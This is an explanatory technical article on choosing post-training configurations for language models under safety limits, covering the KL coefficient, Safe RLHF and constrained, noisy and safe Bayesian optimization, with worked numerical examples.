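# Choosing training configurations for language models under safety constraints

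## The problem of choosing a training configuration under a safety limit

A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one small piece of it after another. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then teach it to follow instructions and refuse requests it should not fulfil, a stage called post-training. Before each training run, they choose which data to include and in what proportions, how large a step the training algorithm takes, how much weight each aim gets, and other settings. A complete set of these choices is called a configuration, or recipe. Developers usually pick the recipe whose model scores best on performance tests, but the recipe also affects how often the model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

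Constrained and safe Bayesian optimization are statistical search methods for problems where each trial is expensive and the result must stay within a limit. In principle, they suit a developer who wants the best-performing recipe whose measured safety stays within set bounds. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used them this way on alignment recipes. The case for them therefore rests on related work, including the theory of the methods, experiments on individual training settings, and searches that had other aims.

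### Training methods and the settings they leave open

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare pairs of answers, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used this sequence to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They had about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

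A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from, so RLHF adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the SFT model. Write q for a prompt, y for a response, r(q, y) for the reward and π(y|q) for the probability that the model gives response y. Training then looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(q, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π_ref, and the KL coefficient β sets the price of moving. The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

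π(y|q) ∝ π_ref(y|q) · exp(r(q, y)/β)

The best model is the reference model with probability shifted towards high-reward responses, and β controls the size of the shift. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one earns one point more reward, the best model produces that response 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. A higher β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference model, while a lower β makes it follow the reward more closely, including the reward's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes how training without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. For safety, this means that a high β preserves both the refusals taught in the SFT stage and the harmful answers that stage failed to remove.

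Rafailov and colleagues used the solution to eliminate the reward model. Solving for r expresses the reward as β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so direct preference optimization (DPO) can train the language model directly on the preference pairs with an ordinary classification loss. The coefficient β remains in the loss and still has to be chosen.

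Published values of β vary widely. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives 0.1 as the usual default for DPO and also tries 0.05, while *WildTrace* (2026) uses 5 to train a 7-billion-parameter model from the open Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on that family, reports that removing the KL term from its reinforcement learning caused neither instability nor over-optimisation. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several other groups that got better performance at β = 0. However, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective at β = 0 does not refer to the original model, so training can cause catastrophic forgetting, and better performance does not show whether a model has forgotten safety behaviour.

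The data mixture is also a setting. *ReSI* (2026), a method for improving safety over repeated rounds, lists one stage with 14,481 harmful prompts and 4,098 benign ones, followed by a stage with 1,185 harmful and 1,059 benign. The learning rate (the size of the training step) drops by a factor of 100 between the two. Reward weights are another setting. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) score responses to harmful requests with a weight of 0.75 on the final answer and 0.25 on the visible reasoning before it, which they describe as a simple way to emphasise the answer. Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to limit declines in performance on standard language benchmarks, and the share of that text must also be chosen.

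Developers often choose training settings with a small grid search. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which trains models to classify unsafe content, tries three values of β with two learning rates and keeps the pair with the best validation score. Six runs per method are practical for a small model with a light form of fine-tuning. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the supervised fine-tuning stage alone involved four learning rates, each run on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. At the developers' quoted price of $2 per GPU-hour, each learning rate cost about $18,000 to test, before evaluation. They had developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and even at that scale they found reinforcement-learning experiments too slow and expensive to cover the full space of datasets and algorithms.

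### The formal problem

Let x be a configuration, f(x) the performance of the model it produces, and g₁(x), g₂(x) and so on the safety measures, each scored so that lower is safer. For each measure the developer sets a limit τ. The problem is to

maximise f(x) subject to g_j(x) ≤ τ_j for every j.

A configuration is feasible if it meets every limit. Nobody has a formula for f or for any g_j, so the only way to learn their values for a configuration is to train the model and test it. Each measurement is the true value plus noise, because the test uses a finite number of prompts and because training again with another random seed would give a somewhat different model.

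A safety measure also needs a fixed procedure before a search can use it. Latif and colleagues define the unsafe rate as the share of responses that a judge marks unsafe, and stress that it depends on the judge, the prompts, the inference mode and how the model samples its text. They tested the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the same weights in two modes, and the unsafe rate rose from 31.7% with step-by-step "thinking" off to 40.8% with it on. The choice of test can also determine whether a model meets a safety limit, as their figures for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model show. After SFT, its unsafe rate was 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and 4.8% on AILuminate, two sets of harmful requests. After the last stage of training, the rates were 3.9% and 9.8%. Under a 5% limit, a developer who used only SORRY-Bench would accept both versions, but one who used both tests would reject the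 final model.

In this example with invented figures, a developer varies two settings, the share of safety examples in the training data and β. Helpfulness is a score out of 100. At most 5% of answers to 500 harmful requests may be harmful, and the model may refuse at most 10% of 500 harmless requests.

| Configuration | Safety data | β | Helpfulness | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Within limits? |
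|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.05 | 74 | 9.0% | 3% | No |
| B | 10% | 0.10 | 70 | 4.0% | 7% | Yes, as measured |
| C | 10% | 0.05 | 72 | 5.6% | 6% | No, as measured |
| D | 30% | 0.10 | 66 | 1.0% | 18% | No |

A search would return A if it considered only performance, and D if it only minimised harmful answers, although D refuses nearly one in five harmless requests. With both limits applied, it would return B. However, the margin between B and C is small. With 500 prompts and a true rate near 5%, the measured rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, so C may actually be feasible and B may not be.

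### How Bayesian optimization searches

*Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Gelbart, Snoek and Adams, 2014) introduces a problem with the same structure, in which a food company wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95% of tasters like. Baking and tasting every recipe would take too long. Bayesian optimization uses computation to decide which recipe to try next, on the assumption that computation takes far fewer resources than a trial.

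It starts with a surrogate, a statistical model fitted to the trials so far. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown scores at any set of configurations as jointly normal. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), states how strongly the scores of two configurations should be correlated, and it normally falls as the configurations grow further apart. Given measured scores y, centred on zero, the prediction for an untried x has mean and variance

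μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

K holds the kernel values between the configurations already tried, k(x) holds the kernel values between x and each of those configurations, and s² is the variance of the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted sum of past scores, with configurations similar to x generally getting the most weight. The standard deviation σ(x) is small near past trials and grows away from them. Gelbart and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian process to the objective and to each constraint. When a constraint is based on counts, such as the number of tasters who liked a cookie or the number of answers a judge marked harmful, the formulas no longer hold exactly, so Gelbart and colleagues use sampling methods. The surrogate relies on the assumption that neighbouring configurations behave alike. If a slight cut in β makes a training run collapse,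 the surrogate will predict badly there.

The acquisition function then turns the predictions into one score per untried configuration. A common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which x would beat a target t, counting any shortfall as zero. For a score to be maximised it is

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − t)] = σ(x) · [z · Φ(z) + φ(z)], with z = (μ(x) − t)/σ(x)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. In the example, t is 70, the helpfulness of B. Suppose the surrogate predicts 71 ± 1 for a configuration close to B and 69 ± 5 for one far from anything tried. The expected improvements are 1.08 and 1.53, so the search goes to the distant configuration although its predicted score is lower. Expected improvement ignores the safety limits, and Gelbart and colleagues correct for this by multiplying it by the predicted probability that the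 limits hold.

The developer trains the winning configuration, runs the evaluation suite on the model, adds the new scores to the data and refits the surrogate. The developer repeats these steps until the budget runs out.

### Limits inside training and limits on the finished model

A safety limit can also enter earlier, in the training objective. The best-known method is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. The method uses these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model whose output is positive for harmful responses. Training then maximises the average reward while holding the average cost below a threshold. To enforce the threshold, the method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. During training, λ rises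 while the average cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below.

With the KL penalty and any fixed λ, the earlier solution still applies, with r − λc replacing r, where c is the cost. The ratio λ/β then determines how strongly the model is pushed away from a harmful response, so λ and β cannot be tuned separately. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) extends the scheme to several constraints, each with its own multiplier.

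Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, and the share of harmful responses on their evaluation set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The later rounds also added new attack prompts and fresh annotations, so the drop cannot be attributed to the moving multiplier alone. To test the multiplier more directly, they replaced it with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. With the extreme weights, either helpfulness or harmlessness improved while the other suffered, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. This is decent evidence for adjusting the trade-off during training, though it comes from one starting model with GPT-4 as the judge.

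Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to how the method trains its cost model and how it enforces the constraint. A cost model trained on comparisons can give a harmless response a harmful score merely because annotators ranked it below another harmless one. In one of their examples, the cost model flags a reply that tells a novelist to have the character call a locksmith. They also object that the moving multiplier secures the constraint only on average over training. They instead train the cost model on plain safe/unsafe labels and use a fixed penalty weight, applied only while the average cost exceeds the threshold. For rewards between 0 and R_max, they show that a weight of at least R_max/ε keeps the optimal model's excess cost within ε, because the penalty for a larger violation would exceed any possible gain in reward. But the guarantee covers only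 the exact optimum, which no real training run is sure to reach, and in practice they use a moderate weight without computing R_max.

*BSO* (2026) builds the safety constraint into DPO-style training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that Safe RLHF lacks. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every model that is run during training to meet the safety limits.

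With an internal constraint, the training algorithm scores individual responses and uses the scores to correct the model's weights within a single run, which comparing finished models cannot do. However, the constraint applies to the average output of a cost model on the training prompts, and the result is only as good as that cost model. External selection can use any measure that yields a number for a finished model, including human attack testing and over-refusal. It can also compare choices that the training algorithm cannot adjust, such as the data mixture or the use of DPO instead of RLHF. But it requires at least one training run per configuration, and it cannot repair a model, so if no candidate configuration brings the rate of harmful answers under 5%, the search ends without a feasible choice.

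Using an internal constraint does not remove the outer problem either, because the constraint has its own settings. Between the first and third rounds, Dai and colleagues moved the cost threshold from 0 to −3, raised the learning rate of the multiplier from 0.01 to 0.04 and cut the weight on imitation data from 8 to 1, while keeping β at 0.1 throughout. Methods that adapt β also have settings. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts β for each preference pair during training, but the developer still supplies its starting value and the size of the adjustments. All of these numbers belong in x. The cost threshold differs from the limit τ because it is on the cost model's own scale, and the developer learns what share of harmful answers an average cost of −3 corresponds to only by training the model and testing it.

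## What the theory of constrained Bayesian optimization provides

The rule of multiplying expected improvement by the probability of meeting the safety limits follows from counting an improvement only when the new model meets them. With one limit, a configuration x that beats the target t earns f(x) − t if g(x) ≤ τ, and zero otherwise. The acquisition function averages this quantity over the surrogate's predictions. If the surrogate treats performance and safety as independent, the average splits into a product, and each further limit adds a factor:

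a(x) = EI(x) · P(g₁(x) ≤ τ₁) · P(g₂(x) ≤ τ₂) · …

When a Gaussian process predicts each safety measure, the probability that configuration x meets limit τ_j is Φ((τ_j − μ_j(x))/σ_j(x)), where μ_j and σ_j are the predicted mean and standard deviation of measure j. The target t is the performance of the best feasible configuration found so far.

Schonlau, Welch and Jones proposed this rule in 1998 for computer simulations that return exact results. Gardner and colleagues, in *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints*, and Gelbart and colleagues independently developed it again in 2014. Gelbart's group also extended it to noisy constraints and to problems where the objective and the constraints can be measured separately.

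### A worked example

Suppose a configuration is acceptable only if at most 5% of its answers to harmful requests are harmful, and the surrogate has made predictions for two untried configurations, U and V. Helpfulness is scored from 0 to 1, so an expected improvement of 0.040 is four points on a 100-point scale.

| Configuration | Expected improvement | Predicted harmful answers | Probability of meeting the limit | Score |
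|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.040 | 4% ± 1 | 0.84 | 0.034 |
| V | 0.060 | 5.5% ± 1 | 0.31 | 0.019 |
| V, less certain | 0.060 | 5.5% ± 3 | 0.43 | 0.026 |
| U, less certain | 0.040 | 4% ± 3 | 0.63 | 0.025 |

The search trains U even though V has a higher expected improvement, because V would probably break the limit. If the uncertainty about V's harmful answers grows from 1 point to 3, V's score rises from 0.019 to 0.026. Greater uncertainty moves the probability of feasibility towards one half, which raises the score of a configuration that the surrogate predicts will fail and lowers the score of one that it predicts will pass. Uncertainty about V alone would not put it ahead of U, because it cannot raise V's score above 0.030. But if the uncertainty is equally high for both, V scores slightly higher than U, and the developer trains a model that is more likely than not to break the limit.

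The rule permits this because a failed trial wastes only a training run. It also ignores how badly a trial fails, so a model that answers 6% of harmful requests and one that answers 60% both score zero. A developer who must never produce the second model needs a safe method such as SafeOpt, which limits the configurations it tries.

The limits can also dominate the score when there are many of them. A configuration with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent limits has only a 35% chance of meeting them all.

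### What the early applications showed

Gelbart and colleagues tried the rule on three tuning problems. In one, they tuned five settings of a topic model, which sorts the vocabulary of a document collection into themes, and required each theme to concentrate on a fairly small set of words. In another, they tuned eleven settings of a neural network for recognising handwritten digits, which had to have fewer than a million weights and train without diverging. For comparison, they ran ordinary Bayesian optimization and recorded every violation as the worst possible score. The constrained version did clearly better on both of these problems. Recording violations this way makes the scores drop sharply at the edge of the feasible region, and a Gaussian process fits such jumps badly.

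This is a reason for developers of language models to record the rate of harmful answers separately instead of giving unsafe models a helpfulness score of zero. The rate is also more informative, since 5.1% and 40% are both failures but suggest very different next trials.

The remaining problem was to tune a sampler for Bayesian statistics, with standard convergence tests as constraints. After 50 iterations, the search found settings that produced about 97,000 effective samples in five minutes, compared with 1,100 for a typical configuration. That configuration was an untuned default, so the gain is stronger evidence for the value of tuning than for this particular acquisition function.

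### When no trial is certainly feasible

Noisy measurements make the target t, the best feasible value so far, uncertain. In the earlier table of four configurations, 500 prompts were too few to settle whether B, with a helpfulness of 70 and 4.0% harmful answers, or C, with 72 and 5.6%, was feasible. If C's true rate is 4.9%, t is about 72. If B's true rate is 5.1% and C's is 5.6%, t is undefined because none of the four is feasible.

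Gelbart and colleagues require each limit to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, rather than with certainty. They set t to the best predicted performance among configurations that meet this requirement. With δ = 0.05, B would not qualify on its own measurement, because the standard error is about 0.9 points and the probability that its true rate is below 5% is therefore roughly 0.87. At the same measured rate, the test would need about 1,040 prompts to reach 0.95, and this calculation leaves out the variation between training runs. The required confidence applies to each limit separately, so if ten independent limits each hold with probability 0.95, the probability that all ten hold is about 0.60.

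*Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2017) describes a further weakness in this repair. A configuration that performs well but falls short of the required confidence keeps a high expected improvement, so the search keeps returning to it or its neighbours until the confidence is high enough. When measurements are noisy, this can use up much of the budget.

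Their alternative, noisy expected improvement, needs no single value of t. The computer draws from the surrogate one plausible set of true scores for all the configurations tried so far. Within that draw there is no noise, so the best feasible configuration is plain and the original formula applies. The computer repeats this for many draws and averages the results:

NEI(x) = average over draws of a(x | true scores in the draw)

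In some draws B is feasible and C is not, so t is near 70, while in others both are feasible and t is near 72. A configuration gets a high average if it would be an improvement in many of these draws. The average has no closed formula, but estimating it from evenly spread draws takes little computation. On one test problem, 16 such draws located the best next trial as accurately as 50 ordinary random draws.

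Letham and colleagues compared noisy expected improvement with three other methods on four artificial problems, repeating each search 100 times with 50 trials per search. It gave the best results overall, though another method matched it on one problem. They also used it in two real experiments at Facebook. In one, they tuned six parameters of a system that selects and ranks content, where the measurement error was about as large as the effects of interest. They tested 31 spread-out configurations and then three that the method proposed. Those three included a feasible configuration that performed better than the existing system and everything in the first batch.

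The other experiment tuned seven settings of the compiler that runs Facebook's code, to reduce processor time without increasing peak memory use. After 30 initial trials, the method chose 70 more. The median probability of feasibility rose from 0.77 in the initial set to 0.89, and the 83rd trial reduced processor time the most without using more memory. The company adopted the results. Neither experiment ran another method for comparison, so the evidence that this one is better comes from the artificial problems. The real experiments do show that a noisy, constrained search can find improvements within 34 to 100 trials, a number that is conceivable for small language models.

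Noisy expected improvement has two limitations that matter for training runs. It assigns no value to repeating a configuration, so it would never select the same one for training with another random seed, even when the developer most needs to know how much the safety measure varies between seeds. It also assigns no value to an infeasible trial, although such a trial can show where the boundary of the feasible region lies.

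### Searching before anything is feasible

At the start of a search, a developer may not yet have found a feasible configuration. In the earlier table, A gave too many harmful answers and D refused too many harmless requests, so a developer who had tried only those two would have no target. In that case, Gelbart and colleagues drop expected improvement and choose the configuration with the highest probability of meeting every limit. They argue that the search will not get stuck. Because each configuration is either feasible or not, further trials in a region either find a feasible one or lower the estimated probability there until another region looks better.

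This does not use the performance data. Letham and colleagues instead assign a fixed penalty to having no feasible solution, so when two configurations are equally likely to be feasible, their rule ranks the one with better predicted performance higher.

Requiring too much confidence that a configuration is feasible can also make the search worse. Letham and colleagues tested a software package that required 99% confidence in each constraint. In many iterations no configuration met that standard, so the package ignored performance and searched only for a feasible configuration. It did worse than a version of the same method that accepted any configuration whose predicted mean met the limits. This is a reason for developers to use a moderate confidence level during the search, then test the chosen model more strictly on fresh data.

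### Measuring performance and safety separately

An automated test for harmful answers may take minutes, while human attack testing takes weeks. Expected improvement cannot be used to choose which measurement to make. In an unexplored region, neither a good performance score nor a good safety score is enough on its own to establish a new feasible best, so the expected improvement from either measurement is zero. Gelbart and colleagues therefore choose the configuration with the usual rule, then choose the measurement they expect to be most informative about where the best feasible configuration is.

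Hernández-Lobato, Gelbart and colleagues (2015), in *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, make that information the basis of the whole method. Let x* be the unknown best feasible configuration. The surrogate implies a probability distribution over where x* lies, and the entropy H of that distribution measures the remaining uncertainty. The method chooses the trial that should reduce it most:

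α(x) = H[x* | data] − E[H[x* | data and the result at x]]

The expected reduction in uncertainty about x*, the best configuration that meets the constraints, is hard to compute directly for a trial at x. Because mutual information is symmetric, this reduction equals the uncertainty about the trial's result minus the average uncertainty about that result that would remain if x* were known. The second form is easier to approximate. The approximation is a sum with one term for the objective and one for each constraint, so the search can compare the value of measuring each of them. The search can also start without a feasible trial.

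The same group tested measuring the objective and constraints separately in *A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search* (Hernández-Lobato, Gelbart and colleagues, 2015). They used an artificial problem with a simple objective and two constraints, only one of which affected the solution. The method mostly measured that constraint, and it outperformed a version that measured everything at each point. A version that measured each function equally often, but at different points, did no better than measuring everything together, so the benefit came from skipping uninformative measurements.

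The saving would be smaller with language models, because every safety test requires a trained model. After training, though, the developer can run the quick tests first and use human testers only on models that might still be chosen. *Learning What to Evaluate* (Renganathan and Bachman, 2026) extends this approach with a surrogate that learns how objectives and constraints are correlated. When one score largely predicts another, the method can skip measuring the second in that round. The paper reports better results than methods that measure everything and than earlier methods that measure selectively.

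The evidence on whether information-based search beats expected improvement is mixed. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues used both to tune a digit-recognition network that had to make predictions within two milliseconds. When they re-evaluated each method's final choices, counting every violation as a 100% error, the average error was 7.0% for the information-based method and 49% for constrained expected improvement. The re-evaluation also showed that the best scores recorded during the search were too optimistic, because some came from lucky measurements. On the sampler problem from Gelbart and colleagues, the difference between the methods was within the margin of error.

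Letham and colleagues got the opposite result on three of their four artificial problems, where even a simple version of expected improvement beat the information-based method. Their problems were much noisier than those in earlier tests of that method, and they ran five trials at a time before updating the surrogate. A safety measure with a standard error of one percentage point near a 5% limit looks more like their setting, which favours trying noisy expected improvement first for language models.

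### Learning where the boundary lies

Other methods use some trials specifically to map the feasible region. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Adaptive Active Learning of Unknown Constraints* (Zhang, Zhu and Chen, 2023) presents COBALT, which puts a confidence interval around each predicted safety measure. COBALT treats a configuration as feasible with high confidence if the whole interval is below the limit, discards it if the whole interval is above the limit, and otherwise leaves it undecided. With intervals of two standard deviations, U's interval in the worked example would run from 2% to 6% and V's from 3.5% to 7.5%, so both would be undecided.

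COBALT then considers two trials. One would narrow the widest interval among the undecided configurations, and the other would test the configuration with the most room to beat the best confidently feasible one. It runs the trial with the larger possible gain. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method locates the best feasible performance to within any small enough margin ε after enough trials. The number of trials in the guarantee grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving ε at least quadruples it.

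The proof assumes that the best feasible configuration lies strictly inside every limit. In safety tuning, this assumption fails if allowing a few more harmful answers always makes the model more helpful, because the best feasible model then sits exactly on the limit. The experiments also used more iterations than most language model developers could run. On a noisy one-dimensional problem, only COBALT reliably found the optimum within 2,000 iterations. On two of the six main tasks, it trailed the other methods early on, when a developer limited to a few dozen runs would have to stop.

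*Bayesian Optimisation for Constrained Problems* (Ungredda and Branke, 2021) presents a method that values a possible trial, feasible or not, by how much it is expected to improve the configuration the developer finally chooses. Information about the constraint boundary therefore counts indirectly, through its effect on that choice. The paper proves that the method finds the optimum from a finite set of configurations if the budget is unlimited. *Convergence Rates of Constrained Expected Improvement* (2025) bounds how far the best result from constrained expected improvement can fall short of the optimum, assuming that the kernel correctly describes the smoothness of the objective and constraint. Such results show that a method is sound in the long run, but they give little assurance about an early training run, such as the 30th.

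Ungredda and Branke's rule for the final choice multiplies each model's predicted performance by its probability of feasibility and picks the highest product. A model with a helpfulness of 74 and a 90% chance of being feasible scores 66.6, and one with 66 and a 99% chance scores 65.3, so the rule picks the first, even though it is ten times as likely to break a limit. That suits a risk-neutral developer who considers an infeasible model worthless but not harmful. A developer for whom a violation does real damage should set the acceptable risk first and then maximise performance within it.

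### Fairness as a precedent

*Fair Bayesian Optimization* (Perrone, Donini and colleagues, 2020) is the closest early precedent for tuning under a safety limit. It tunes classifiers, such as models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A common fairness measure is the difference between two groups in the share of people given a positive prediction. The developer sets a ceiling on that difference, such as 0.1, and the search maximises accuracy using the same product of expected improvement and probability of feasibility.

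Perrone and colleagues changed only the hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, and found that these had a large effect on fairness. For random forests on the reoffending task, accepting a drop in accuracy from 0.69 to 0.67 reduced unfairness from 0.13 to 0.04. Across random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, the search was competitive with methods that build fairness into the training of a particular kind of model, and it outperformed methods that alter the input data. Settings that limit overfitting tended to go with fairer results.

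The structure applies to language models almost unchanged, because the search needs only each trained model's settings and scores. The search can also tune the settings of a specialised fairness method, just as a developer might tune the cost threshold in Safe RLHF. Perrone and colleagues preferred setting a fixed limit to mapping every trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because mapping uses trials on models that nobody would accept.

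These classifiers, however, take far less compute to train than language models, and a difference between group rates is a simpler quantity than harmfulness, which depends on the choice of prompts and judge. The success of fairness tuning makes safety tuning plausible, but it is weak evidence of how many training runs safety tuning would need.

### Are performance and safety independent?

Every version of the product rule above assumes that the surrogate's errors about performance and safety are unrelated. Performance and safety themselves can still vary together. For example, helpfulness and harmful answers can both fall as the share of safety data rises, and two separate Gaussian processes can each learn that trend. But if a model turns out more compliant than predicted, it may be both more helpful and more likely to answer harmful requests than predicted, which would make the errors related.

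Suppose the surrogate expects both U and V to match the target t exactly, and its errors about helpfulness and harmful answers have a correlation of 0.7. The product rule gives U a score of 0.034 and V a score of 0.019, but the correct scores are 0.023 and 0.003. The rule overstates V's value about sixfold because V would mostly beat the target when it also broke the limit. If the correlation were −0.7, so that unexpectedly helpful models also tended to be unexpectedly safe, the correct score for both would be about 0.040.

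The same problem arises between the limits. Suppose a configuration has a 70% chance of meeting the limit on harmful answers and a 70% chance of meeting the limit on over-refusal. Multiplying these gives a 49% chance of meeting both, but the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. A model that refuses more than expected tends to give fewer harmful answers but over-refuse more, which suggests a figure toward the lower end. *Coupling and selecting constraints in Bayesian optimization under uncertainties* (2022) models the constraints jointly for a similar reason, but still treats them as independent of the objective. Perrone and colleagues propose the simpler option of recording only whether a model met all the limits. This avoids multiplying probabilities but discards the margin by which the model met each limit.

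Experiments suggest that the independence assumption often matters less than these figures imply. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization under Bivariate Gaussian Process* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a version of the rule that allows for correlation and tests it on the curing of a composite material, with four settings. Over 30 repetitions of 150 steps, it performed about the same as the independent version and took three times as long to compute. The model was restrictive because it used one correlation for the whole search space, and separate surrogates may already predict well enough after 150 steps with only four settings. In Facebook's ranking experiment, the objective and the constraint had a correlation of magnitude 0.78, and the independent method still found an improvement. Letham and colleagues nevertheless called extending the method to correlated objectives and constraints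 an open challenge, and Renganathan and Bachman's results suggest that a more flexible joint model can help.

None of these tests involved language models, for which there would be fewer trials and the conflict between helpfulness and refusal could be stronger. After the first dozen or so runs, a developer could check the assumption with very little computation by predicting each run's results from the other runs and seeing whether the errors for helpfulness and harmful answers rise and fall together. If they do, a joint surrogate is worth the extra computation, which is tiny compared with that of a training run.

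## What safe Bayesian optimization guarantees and what it assumes

Safe Bayesian optimization starts from configurations the developer knows to be safe and moves outwards, trying a new one only when earlier results imply, with high probability, that it meets every safety limit. Constrained expected improvement, by contrast, will try a configuration that probably breaks a limit if the possible gain is large enough. The best-known safe method is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced in 2015. Engineers and doctors have used it and its variants on robots and medical implants, where a bad trial can wreck a machine or hurt a patient.

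### How SafeOpt works

The search needs a starting set of at least one configuration that the developer already knows is safe. Before any trials, the surrogate is equally uncertain everywhere, so the developer cannot use it to identify any safe configuration. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that, for learning agents in general, nobody can certify any behaviour as safe without assumptions about the system.

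For performance and for each safety measure, the surrogate gives a lower and an upper confidence bound:

l(x) = μ(x) − κσ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

The number κ sets the width of the interval. Each round then has five steps:

1. Update the bounds with the latest results, keeping the tighter of the old and new values. A configuration that has once counted as safe then stays safe.
2. Enlarge the safe set. A new configuration x′ joins if, for every safety measure g, some x already in the set satisfies u_g(x) + L · d(x, x′) ≤ τ. Here d is the distance between the two configurations, and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that g can change per unit of distance.
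3. Within the safe set, list the configurations that might be best, which are those whose upper bound on performance is at least as high as every lower bound in the set.
4. List the configurations that might enlarge the set. For these, a result as good as the lower bound l_g(x) would bring in at least one new configuration.
5. From the two lists together, train the configuration with the widest interval on any measure.

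Early trials mostly enlarge the safe set, because the surrogate is usually least certain at the set's edge. When the budget runs out, the developer takes the configuration in the safe set with the highest lower bound on performance.

Suppose the limit is 5% harmful answers, and a recipe with 20% safety data has an interval of 1% to 3% for its rate of harmful answers. The developer is sure that this rate changes by at most half a percentage point for each point of safety data. The upper bound is two points below the limit, so recipes with as little as 16% safety data are safe. If training at 16% gives an interval of 1.8% to 3.4%, the safe set extends to 12.8%. If training at 12.8% then gives 3.0% to 4.4%, the set extends only to 11.6%, because the steps shrink as the upper bound nears the limit.

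### What the proof guarantees

The original SafeOpt had a single safety condition, a minimum level of performance. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to any number of separate safety measures. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial meets every limit, and that after enough trials the recommended configuration is within ε of the best one the search can reach.

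The safety probability covers the whole search, which is a much stronger guarantee than one for each trial. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves only the weaker guarantee, for each iteration. If each of 30 trials is safe with probability 99%, the chance that all of them are safe could be as low as 70%. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) tried to get the stronger guarantee from constrained expected improvement by dividing an allowed failure probability of 10% among all the trials. The search became so cautious that it missed the best configuration.

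SafeOpt's guarantee of quality covers only configurations that a chain of safe steps connects to the starting set. If every path from the current recipe to a better one passes through recipes that break a limit, SafeOpt will never find the better one. The proof's worst-case bound on the number of trials is also very large. It exceeds 17,000 if 100 configurations are reachable, the noise is a tenth of the typical variation in scores, and the developer wants to come within that same amount of the best score. Practical searches have stopped far earlier.

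### Results on machines and patients

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that tuned real hardware with Bayesian optimization, and traces safe search in this field to 2016 work by Berkenkamp's group. The group tuned the flight controller of a small drone. In one experiment, the controller had two settings, the only limit was a minimum level of performance, and the search area deliberately included settings certain to cause a crash. In 30 trials, the search improved the controller and tried no unsafe setting. If the trials were independent, 30 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

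In a second experiment, with a different controller, a minimum performance requirement did not keep the drone safe. Settings that made the drone change position quickly scored well but amplified measurement noise, and the search moved towards them until the drone crashed. When Berkenkamp and colleagues added a limit on how fast the drone could rotate, the search stopped before reaching the dangerous settings. Similarly, a developer who set only a minimum helpfulness score would risk trying unsafe configurations that score well on helpfulness.

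Sui and colleagues' method, StageOpt, first expands the safe set as far as it can, then searches inside it for the best configuration. This suits cases where safety and performance have different scales or need different tests. They used it to choose electrode patterns for a paralysed patient whose spinal implant was meant to restore grip. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the method tried no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials it clearly surpassed the physicians' best choice. The physicians judged that the safe set was fully expanded after 300 to 400 trials. Most developers could not afford nearly that many training runs.

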